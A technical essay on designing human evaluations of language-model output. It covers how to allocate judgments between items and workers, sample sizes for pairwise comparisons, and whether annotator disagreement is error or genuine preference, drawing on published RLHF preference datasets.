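Consider a study with N items and k workers per item, in which each worker scores how much better system A's text is than system B's. The result is uncertain for two reasons. The systems' true difference varies between items, since A may be better at science questions and B at jokes, and workers disagree about the same item. If a is the variance between items and b is the variance between workers on one item, the average for one item has a variance of a + b/k. The average over N items then has

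variance = a/N + b/(Nk)

The table compares three ways to allocate 600 judgments when a = 1 and b = 4. A single worker's reliability is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, as in the first column of the earlier table.

| Items × workers | a/N | b/(Nk) | Total variance | Reliability of one item's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 | 0.0083 | 0.20 |
| 200 × 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0067 | 0.0117 | 0.43 |
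| 120 × 5 | 0.0083 | 0.0067 | 0.0150 | 0.56 |

The b/(Nk) part depends only on the total number of judgments, so it is the same in every row. The a/N part shrinks only with more items. Using one worker per item therefore gives the most precise comparison of the systems, although it gives the least reliable judgment of each item. To match that precision, a study would need 280 items and 840 judgments with three workers per item, or 216 items and 1,080 judgments with five.

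With noisier workers, the order stays the same but the choice matters less. If b were 40 instead of 4, three workers per item would raise the variance by only 5%, compared with 40% in the table.

The calculation assumes that new items are free. If preparing an item costs as much as c judgments, the best group size is √(c × b/a). With the values above, that is two workers when an item costs as much as one judgment, and six when an expert writes each prompt for nine times the price of a judgment. A researcher with only 200 documents also has to assign more workers to each document to collect more than 200 judgments.

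A study with one worker per item can't measure agreement between workers. One solution is to give 50 items to three workers each and another 450 items to one worker each, which also takes 600 judgments. This lets the researcher estimate r, but if every item counts equally, the variance is 0.0095, about 14% more than with 600 items judged once each.

### What the experiments found

Riley and colleagues tested the trade-off for ranking systems. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators for each of 181 documents per language pair. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these judgments, then checked how often every significant difference between systems in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

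As the formula predicts, studies with one translator per document were consistently more stable than studies with two translators per document and half as many documents. But Riley and colleagues caution that professionals following a strict error-marking scheme may differ from other raters.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports similar results for emotion labels. It compared spreading a fixed budget of labels over all items with concentrating it on fewer items, at 15 combinations of dataset and budget. Spreading was better in all 15 and significantly better in 14. On the three datasets, a second additional label on the same item reduced prediction error by only 32–38% as much as the first. The paper doesn't present this as a rule for every project.

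Other researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to real ratings, such as how toxic people found social media comments. They used it to simulate one model that gave the same mix of answers as people and another that was slightly worse, then checked whether a test could tell the two apart. When they measured how far each model's average answer was from the human average, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 responses per item. They suggest that up to 100 could be worthwhile.

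The difference comes mostly from what they measured. With few responses per item, the human average is noisy, so even a perfect model appears to make errors. The researchers took the absolute size of each error, so positive and negative errors couldn't cancel across items. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding responses per item. A win rate between two systems is also an average of simple choices, so the formula above is a better guide to it than the first measure.

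Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this work to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 judgments or fewer in total, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten workers per item. Korn and Welty recommend more items for checking a model against the majority's answer, and more workers for capturing the range of opinion. They also say that around 1,000 judgments can be enough, but a researcher who has already chosen a measure may need more, because the finding covers only the best-performing measure on each dataset.

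Even the advice about majority answers doesn't always hold. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), the best group size for accuracy against the majority's answer, at the smallest sufficient budget, was one worker per item for toxic comments, 40 for the safety of chatbot conversations and 100 for a dataset in which people from 21 countries judged whether texts were offensive. When opinion is divided, one worker's answer is a poor standard. None of these datasets contains rankings of texts, so they are better evidence about checking a model against human labels than about comparing two systems by preference.

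Measuring how people's preferences are distributed requires several workers per item, whatever the budget. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of chatbot responses for this purpose. Three workers can only split 3–0 or 2–1, which is very weak evidence of whether the wider public is divided 60–40 or 90–10. Even with 25 workers, the estimate for an evenly split preference is only accurate to within about 20 percentage points either way.

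Testing whether a language model could replace one of the workers also requires several workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human judgment on each item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. The test requires at least three human judgments per item, but about 100 items were often enough.

### When a few workers do most of the judging

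The variance formula assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. In practice, people who like a task keep doing it, and Karpinska and colleagues saw a few workers rate more than half of the stories. If one of these workers strongly prefers system A's style, that preference affects every item they judge.

With M workers who share the judgments equally, the formula becomes

variance = a/N + b/(Nk) + w/M

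where w is the variance between workers in how much they generally prefer one system to the other. Even a small w matters. In the 600 × 1 design, if w is 0.1 and ten workers do 60 items each, the new term adds 0.01, and the variance rises from 0.0083 to 0.0183. The 600 judgments are then worth only about 270 judgments from separate people. With 100 workers, the term adds just 0.001.

Giving the same ten workers more items can't reduce the term. Dividing the work unequally makes it larger, because M then overstates the effective number of workers. If one of the ten does half the work and the others share the rest equally, the term rises from 0.01 to 0.028.

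*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated a study with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, and varied the total number of annotators from 3 to 75. The chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply when a few annotators did all the judging, even though the number of judgments stayed the same.

Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this in their follow-up. The toxicity data came in batches of 20 comments, and the same people labelled a whole batch. In the simulation, 500 judgments were enough to tell two models apart by accuracy when every judgment was treated as separate, but 2,500 were needed when the batches were taken into account. The researchers tested no budgets between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. For some other measures, the required budget only doubled among the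 budgets tested.

The simplest remedy is to limit how many items each worker can judge, but the researcher must then pay to recruit, train and test more people. Zhang and colleagues spent about $43 to find each worker who passed their tests. Riley and colleagues recommend giving workers equal shares of the items, but in their study this made the English–German rankings more stable and the English–Chinese rankings less stable. They attribute the English–Chinese result to large differences between the Chinese raters' judgments of single documents.

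The researchers have much stronger evidence for having the same person judge every system's translation of a document. With this rule, the English–German rankings were about twice as stable as without it. A harsh rater then marks down all the systems alike, instead of only the ones they happened to be assigned. Full rankings and pairwise choices already have this advantage.

### How many judgments does a comparison need?

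The power of a study is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a major language-technology conference in 2019, with three workers and 100 items, had too little power unless the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more workers per item, even when the judgments varied relatively little. The paper recommends using more workers per item, which makes sense if the number of items is fixed at 100, but money for 1,000 judgments would usually be better spent on more items than on more workers per item.

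Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for how many pairwise judgments a study needs. If workers prefer one system's texts with probability 0.5 + δ, about 2.63/δ² judgments give a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. The formula leaves out ties and assumes that judgments are independent.

If three workers judge each item, their judgments are partly redundant, so the researcher has to multiply the total number of judgments by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of workers per item and r is the correlation between their judgments of the same item. This multiplier is also the denominator of the Spearman–Brown formula. The last column of the table assumes r = 0.2, which makes the multiplier 1.4.

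| Share who prefer the better system | Judgments, one worker per item | Judgments, three workers per item |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 6,600 | 9,200 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 1,470 |
| 60% | 260 | 370 |
| 64% | 130 | 190 |
| 70% | 66 | 92 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of judgments needed. In the invented example at the start, careless clicking cut system A's share from 70% to 64%, which raises the number needed from 66 to 130, as the table shows.

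Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one of Lee's examples, 56% of 50 judgments favour one model, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgments. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true share is 70%, 66 judgments would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to find. A researcher can use a pilot this small to identify a very large lead, but not to choose between buying 200 judgments and 2,000. It is safer to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter and plan the study to detect it.

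Lee also looked at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each, the typical lead was large enough to detect with 26 judgments. Six pairs (17.6%) had a δ of 0.10 or less. Lee states that all six need at least 500 judgments, but by Lee's own formula a δ of 0.10 needs only 263, and the median pair of the six needs 506. Lee is still right to warn that a study of 200 judgments can miss a difference that users would notice.

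Concentrating judgments on the most informative prompts rarely helps. Lee proves that when the difference between systems is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing up the judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. A two-stage study, which screens the kinds of prompt and then concentrates on the most informative ones, helps only if a few kinds account for most of the difference. Even then, a system that wins on those prompts may not win on the full range.

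### Adding workers only to contested items

When the aim is to label each item well, a researcher can often save money by starting with fewer workers. The simplest method is to ask two people and add a third only if they disagree. If the first two agree, a third can't change the majority, so the result is the same as with three workers on every item. Two workers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, so this method uses an average of 2.42 workers per pair instead of 3. For a majority of five, stopping once three workers agree lowers the average from 5 to 3.9.

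More elaborate methods also estimate each worker's accuracy and stop collecting labels when confidence in the answer is high enough. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) reports that on a dataset about opinions of the weather, reaching 88% accuracy took 12 people per item with a fixed group size and an average of six with an adaptive one. In *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) saved less on one of Meta's datasets, where their method needed 81% as many labels to match a baseline that chose the number of labels at random. They write that items in most practical tasks get at most three labels, so there isn't much left to save. Their method also treats workers who resemble the others as accurate, so it would overrate the accuracy of a group that shared a bias.

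To build *HelpSteer2*, a dataset for training reward functions, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA added workers when the first ones disagreed. Three people scored the helpfulness of each chatbot response from 0 to 4, and two more scored it if the first three scores differed by more than 2. An average of 3.41 people scored each response, so about a fifth of the responses got the extra two.

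They then kept only the three scores that agreed most, out of up to five for each response, which is harder to defend. They later dropped about 10% of the responses because the remaining scores were too far apart. Over the whole project, they and their contractor excluded about half of the judgments. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.791, partly because they had clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable people, but also because they had kept the scores that agreed.

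When workers choose between two texts, at least three of any five votes must match, so keeping the three most similar votes always produces a unanimous group, even if everyone votes at random. Scores from 0 to 4 leave more room for disagreement, but keeping the three most similar still exaggerates agreement. The later dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three most similar judgments, in its case for direct preferences. A researcher who pays for five judgments should normally use all five.

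Liao and colleagues go further and cancel judgments before anyone makes them. Their method predicts which workers are likely to disagree with the majority on an image-labelling task and removes those assignments. In tests on two large datasets, it cut repeat judgments by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority's labels. However, they measured success against the majority, so the tests can't show whether the cancelled judgments were wrong. If workers were judging preferences instead, the same method could exclude people with unusual taste.

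Researchers can also choose which texts to compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that Swiss InfoGain, an adaptive method that aims to get the most information from each comparison, worked better when the budget was tight. With an almost unlimited budget, a method based on Borda and Copeland rankings gave better results than choosing pairs at random.

Adaptive rules work best when disagreement means that an item is difficult but has a right answer. Suppose that workers pick the better text 90% of the time on half of the pairs, and that the public is evenly divided on the other half. If the researcher adds a third worker whenever two disagree, about 74% of the third votes go to the evenly divided pairs, where any majority is due to chance. A fourth and fifth worker would not help on those pairs either. It is better to set a maximum group size in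 advance and record pairs that remain closely divided as ties.

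## Is disagreement error or a real difference in preference?

When workers split evenly over two texts, they may all find the choice hard, or half may strongly prefer one text and half the other. Some may also have misread the question or clicked without reading. The votes can look the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell error from preference. The most useful check is to ask the same worker the same question twice. Few studies do this, and their results are mixed, but people contradict themselves often enough that a split vote alone is weak evidence of different tastes.

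### Four causes of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a literature survey, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the workers. For rankings of text, four causes matter most, and each tends to produce a different pattern of disagreement.

| Cause | The same worker, asked twice | Different workers | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Changes the answer even on easy pairs | Disagree on easy pairs as well as hard ones | Screening and hidden checks |
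| Unclear instructions | Usually repeats the answer | Form camps that read the question differently | Clearer or separate questions |
| Texts of nearly equal quality | Changes the answer on close pairs | Disagree on close pairs, without lasting camps | A tie option |
| Different wants | Usually repeats the answer | Form camps that reappear on similar items | Nothing, if the workers are to keep their own views |

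The patterns overlap. A careless worker who always picks the longer text, for example, looks like someone with a sincere taste for long texts.

Small changes in instructions can affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the workers confirmed that both versions described the same task. Vague questions lower agreement more. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two answers. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

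If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, someone still has to decide which matters more, even after the question is split in two. Splitting it moves that decision from each worker to the researcher.

People who know the task well also agree less often when the texts are similar. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers who compared summaries themselves agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same system, and about 80% when one was machine-written and the other was a human reference. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion probably brought out details that someone had missed, though some people may have given way.

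### Asking the same worker twice

Suppose 70% of all judgments on a pair favour text A. This could be because every worker finds the choice hard and has a 70% chance of picking A each time, or because 70% of workers always pick A and 30% always pick B. In both cases, two different workers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But workers who judge the pair twice give the same answer both times 58% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second.

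More generally, if p is a worker's own probability of picking A, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × (variance of p between workers)

In the first case, all workers have the same p, so the variance and the difference are both 0. In the second, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the difference is 0.42. A researcher can average this difference over many items to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between workers. As with hidden repeats, the second judgment should come well after the first, because workers who remember their answer will seem more consistent than they are. Estimating a self-agreement of about 70% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 repeats.

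A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers rarely report how well workers agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one of the few recent figures for preferences. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of comparisons (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better, a gap that could be chance.

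Still, 68% is about how often different workers agree in many preference datasets. If that rate is typical, inconsistent choices by individual workers could explain most of the disagreement in those datasets, even if all the workers had the same preferences.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), workers rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. For overall similarity, two workers' ratings were more than one point apart in 21.9% of comparisons. But when workers saw a pair again in reverse order, none of their ratings moved by more than one point. The workers apparently had consistent but different ideas of what makes two texts similar. However, they were rating similarity rather than preference, and one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

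A worker may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

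Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as having no real preference and another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. These counts don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected cases with large differences. They also classified cases by content, so greetings were likely to end up in the "no preference" group.

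Ghafouri and colleagues then analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. When they removed the most inconsistent people, the majority's verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding people for inconsistency can therefore remove a point of view as well as noise.

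Repeating a question also can't show whether workers disagree because they have different preferences or because they interpret the question differently. A worker who thinks "helpful" means "informative" and one who thinks it means "comforting" can each answer consistently. To distinguish the two causes, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing workers about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups use a question differently.

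### Agreement in published preference datasets

OpenAI and Anthropic published the figures that later studies often use for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues hired workers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. They trained the workers with feedback and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained to follow instructions. They selected these contractors partly for agreement with the researchers, then hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test.

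Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It invited US-based MTurk workers with Masters status and later also hired people on Upwork. It chose workers for the quality of their conversations with the chatbot, didn't filter them by agreement, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

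Among newer datasets, *HREF* (2024) had Prolific workers compare responses to instructions, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare long research reports. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated agreement for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses.

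| Dataset | Who judged | What the figure measures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Trained workers, kept for speed and agreement with researchers | Two workers choose the same summary | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 screened contractors | Two workers agree | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second group | Unscreened contractors from the same vendors | Two workers agree | 77.3% |
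| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | MTurk Masters and Upwork workers, chosen for their conversations | A worker and a researcher agree | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowd workers | Workers agree on helpfulness / safety | 69.0% / 66.5% |
| *HREF*, 2024 | Prolific workers with degrees and approval rates over 99%, four per item | Each worker against the others | 67.0% |
| MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences* | Four workers per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
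| HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences* | Three to five workers per pair, including judgments that the published dataset left out | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | 468 Prolific workers, about five per response | Alpha between one worker's score and the others' mean | 0.320 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, 2026 | 16 experts, three per pair | Fleiss' kappa / two experts agree | 0.428 / 71.4% |

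The last column can't be used to rank the datasets because its figures weren't measured the same way. With chance agreement at 50%, the 72% for OpenAI's workers in 2020 is a kappa of 0.44, about the same as the 0.428 for the experts in 2026. The Anthropic figure measures agreement between workers and researchers on only about 320 comparisons. HelpSteer2's 0.389 covers preferences with the excluded judgments restored, so it isn't comparable with the 0.791 that HelpSteer2 reported for filtered helpfulness scores.

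The screened contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other less often than the unscreened ones did. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that screening lowers agreement, because the two groups may have judged different texts. There is also no sign here that screening raised agreement.

The OpenAI summaries provide a rough test of whether disagreement is just error. If one summary in each pair really is better, and workers and researchers all pick it with the same probability, then 72% agreement implies that this probability is about 83%. The majority of three workers would then be right 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that a vote of three workers matched researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single workers, so independent errors fit the data well. But the data would also fit a population in which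 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary in each pair. Only repeated judgments could have distinguished error from real preference.

A similar problem affects claims about the best accuracy a model can reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their choices. This would be right if the experts all agreed on the obvious pairs and guessed on the rest. But the same agreement could also arise if they were equally accurate on every pair, and then a perfect model would match their majority vote 92% of the time. The agreement figure therefore can't show that a model's remaining errors are due to ambiguous pairs.

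### What workers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues called a pair of responses divided if workers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Three of the researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded what seemed to have caused the disagreement, allowing for several causes per pair.

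| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

One ambiguous request told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the database, and the other tried to act like one. Adding a sentence to the prompt would probably settle many disagreements caused by this kind of ambiguity, but not those that arise because some people like headings and others don't.

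The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than workers' errors. Their method can't establish this, because their list of causes has no category for careless judgments. If one response has 356 words and the other has 53, a reader can always attribute a split to some workers liking more detail, even if one worker clicked at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately among themselves about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

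A better method is to have workers explain and review their judgments. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. They then checked their own explanations and one another's. The number of items with several accepted labels fell after people reviewed their own work and again after they reviewed everyone's. Some variation remained after both checks, but many apparent differences of opinion had been mistakes. Questions about logic have firmer answers than most questions of preference, so mistakes may be a smaller share of the disagreement about chatbot responses.

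Other evidence supports the view that people differ in lasting ways. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three sources of disagreement: the difficulty of items, the stable habits of individual workers, and the tendency of particular workers to side with each other. In its case study, the last two accounted for most of the disagreement.

### What Community Alignment found

Most preference datasets are poorly suited to studying differences between people, because only one person judges each prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 prompts. The comparisons come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% are in languages other than English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told participants to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. The median participant made 67 comparisons,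 so researchers can check whether a person's preferences are consistent across prompts.

The researchers had first run a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each. Most sets included answers that differed on one of two dimensions from social science. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

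Preferences varied widely within each country but little between the five countries. Nationality would therefore help little in predicting which answer someone prefers, at least for everyday requests. The researchers think political questions might have divided the countries more.

However, the survey probably overstates how much people differ. If the value prompts were split evenly between the dimensions, each person's score on a dimension averaged about seven choices, with a traditional answer counting as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1. People who chose among the three at random would also get scores centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, in every country. Some of the variation is probably real, because the same values stood out in an exploratory study where people could write their own preferred answers. Checking whether people's scores on half of the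 prompts predicted their scores on the other half would show how much of it is real.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that the choice of texts can hide real differences in preference. They gave 21 language models the same requests, and in English nearly all of the models favoured secular and self-expressive answers. When they sampled four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. When they told a model to write four answers with diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

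Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. A religious annotator might want an answer that mentions faith, but can't choose one if all four answers are secular. Any remaining disagreement will be about things like length and wording. This may be one reason length and format were such common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. High agreement on similar texts therefore doesn't show that people want the same thing.

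### What training on the majority loses

Researchers usually give each pair one label, the majority's choice, before training a reward function. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether scores from reward functions trained this way could distinguish pairs that workers agreed on from pairs that divided them. They used the gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of agreement. The chance of correctly telling a divided pair from an agreed one was 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

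Training on every worker's judgment didn't fix this. It made the reward function less confident overall, but not specifically about pairs that divided the workers. A single score inherently has trouble representing such disagreement, because two texts get the same score whether nobody minds which one they get or half of the people strongly prefer each.

The researchers then trained a reward function to predict both a text's average score and how much people's opinions of it vary. This raised the chance of recognising a divided pair to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the function predicted workers' choices as accurately as before. The improvement shows that some disagreement can be predicted from the texts, which would not be possible if it all came from purely random clicking. But 0.615 is still too low for a researcher to rely on the function to find most divided pairs.

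*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found similar overconfidence in programs trained on majority labels to detect hateful posts. It only hypothesizes that the same is true of reward functions, and it notes that a two-to-one split could result from one person's misreading.

Training the text-writing system can then turn a small majority into near unanimity, a problem that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls preference collapse. If 60% of workers prefer style A to style B, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The standard method uses a penalty to limit how far the system moves from its original behaviour, and training multiplies the odds of producing A by e^(reward gap / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of roughly 58. A system that originally used both styles equally often would therefore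 end up using A about 98% of the time, although 40% of workers preferred B.

### When to average and when to keep the differences

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume there is a right answer and that better instructions, better workers and more judgments will bring the group closer to it. Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), objects to the word "disagreement" because it suggests that two views can't both be valid, and calls plausible differences "human label variation" instead.

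Averaging ranks can hide real differences in preference. Suppose ten people rank four replies to someone who is grieving. Reply A is religious, B is secular, C is warm but neutral, and D is neutral and rather cold. Six people rank them A, C, D, B, and the other four rank them B, C, D, A. The mean ranks are 2.0 for C, 2.2 for A, 2.8 for B and 3.0 for D, so the combined order is C, A, B, D, even though nobody submitted that ranking or put C first.

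C may be the best single reply for everyone, since everybody ranked it second, but a company that can tailor its replies would do better to give each person whichever of A or B they ranked first. Training on the majority's choices would favour A, which four people ranked last.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes preserving disagreement among workers by training several reward functions. If 60% of workers prefer A to B, reward functions making up 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The method doesn't require records of which worker made which choice. But it would also reproduce disagreement caused by careless workers or a confusing question, so it works best after the researcher has dealt with those problems.

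*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests using the task to decide whether to treat disagreement as error. If workers are checking whether a summary contains a false statement, a dissenting answer is usually a mistake or a sign of unclear instructions, and averaging is right. If they are choosing the funnier joke or the more comforting reply, researchers should keep the distribution of answers. A fair comparison of two systems still needs an average when tastes differ, to show which system more people prefer. Researchers should also report whether a 55% win rate comes from general indifference or from two groups with opposite preferences.

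Judgments about harm don't fit either approach well. If one worker in five finds a reply dangerous, a majority vote discards the warning, and a system that matched the distribution would still give the reply to most users. A developer may prefer a fixed rule, such as withholding any reply that a certain share of workers consider dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the judgments of a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately. These are policy decisions that developers can't settle by measuring agreement.

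Many rankings of chatbot answers mix facts with taste. A worker may put an answer last because it is wrong or because it is long, and a single ranking doesn't record which. If researchers ask about accuracy separately, they can average the accuracy judgments and keep the distribution of style preferences. If they publish only averages, people who use the data later can't recover that distribution. HelpSteer2 at first included only mean scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that an update added the individual judgments and urges other researchers to release theirs.

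## Does agreement show that the ranking is right?

Agreement measures only how closely workers match one another, so it can't show that their ranking is right. If most of them like long answers, or few of them know enough to notice a mistake, they can agree that the worse text is better. To check the ranking, a researcher needs a standard from outside the group, such as experts' rankings or texts with deliberate errors. Experiments of both kinds suggest that workers often miss factual errors and reward length and confidence. Experts tend to catch more factual errors, but they share some of the same biases.

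Workers' ignorance can even raise agreement if it leads them to the same wrong answer. Suppose workers compare a correct medical answer with a wrong one that sounds more confident. One worker in five knows the subject and picks the correct answer. If the rest choose at random, 60% of all workers pick correctly and two workers agree 52% of the time. If 90% of the rest pick the confident answer instead, only 28% of all workers pick correctly, but two workers agree 60% of the time. The majority vote of five workers is then right 14% of the time, compared with 68% when the rest choose at random.

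### Stories by people and by GPT-2

Karpinska and colleagues tested approval-rate filters only on human-written stories, but they also collected scores for stories by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. All the workers in the table met the same requirements, and the scores again run from 1 to 5.

| Who judged | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, first day | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
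| Workers, second day | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, third day | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

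When each worker saw only one kind of story, the human and GPT-2 stories received similar scores. The likability score for the human stories rose by 0.36 between the first and second days, although the stories and settings were identical. That rise is larger than any gap between the human and GPT-2 stories on the first day. A researcher who had collected scores for the human stories only on the second day could have reported that GPT-2 had slightly better grammar than people and was nearly as coherent.

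When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they scored GPT-2 clearly lower on everything except grammar. Workers who read only muddled stories may get used to them and score more generously, while a good story on the same screen gives workers a standard to judge against.

Three English teachers rated human stories higher than GPT-2 stories without seeing the two kinds together. The gaps between their ratings of the two kinds were about one and a half times as large as those of workers who saw both. But the teachers scored the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so they could compare the second set with what they remembered of the first. Workers who scored only one kind of story couldn't do this, which may explain part of the teachers' advantage. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers scored only one or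 two. Three certified teachers from Upwork also rated the human stories higher.

The teachers' agreement showed little about how well their averages separated the human stories from the GPT-2 stories. For likability, their alpha was −0.01 on human stories and −0.07 on GPT-2 stories, but the averages differed by 0.73. Each average combined 600 scores, so much of the disagreement about individual stories cancelled out. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, alpha calculated over both sets together would still have been only about 0.02.

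Scoring 200 stories cost $144 with MTurk workers, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork. For 30% more than the MTurk workers cost, the researchers got judges who could tell the stories apart. Experts in medicine or law would cost far more.

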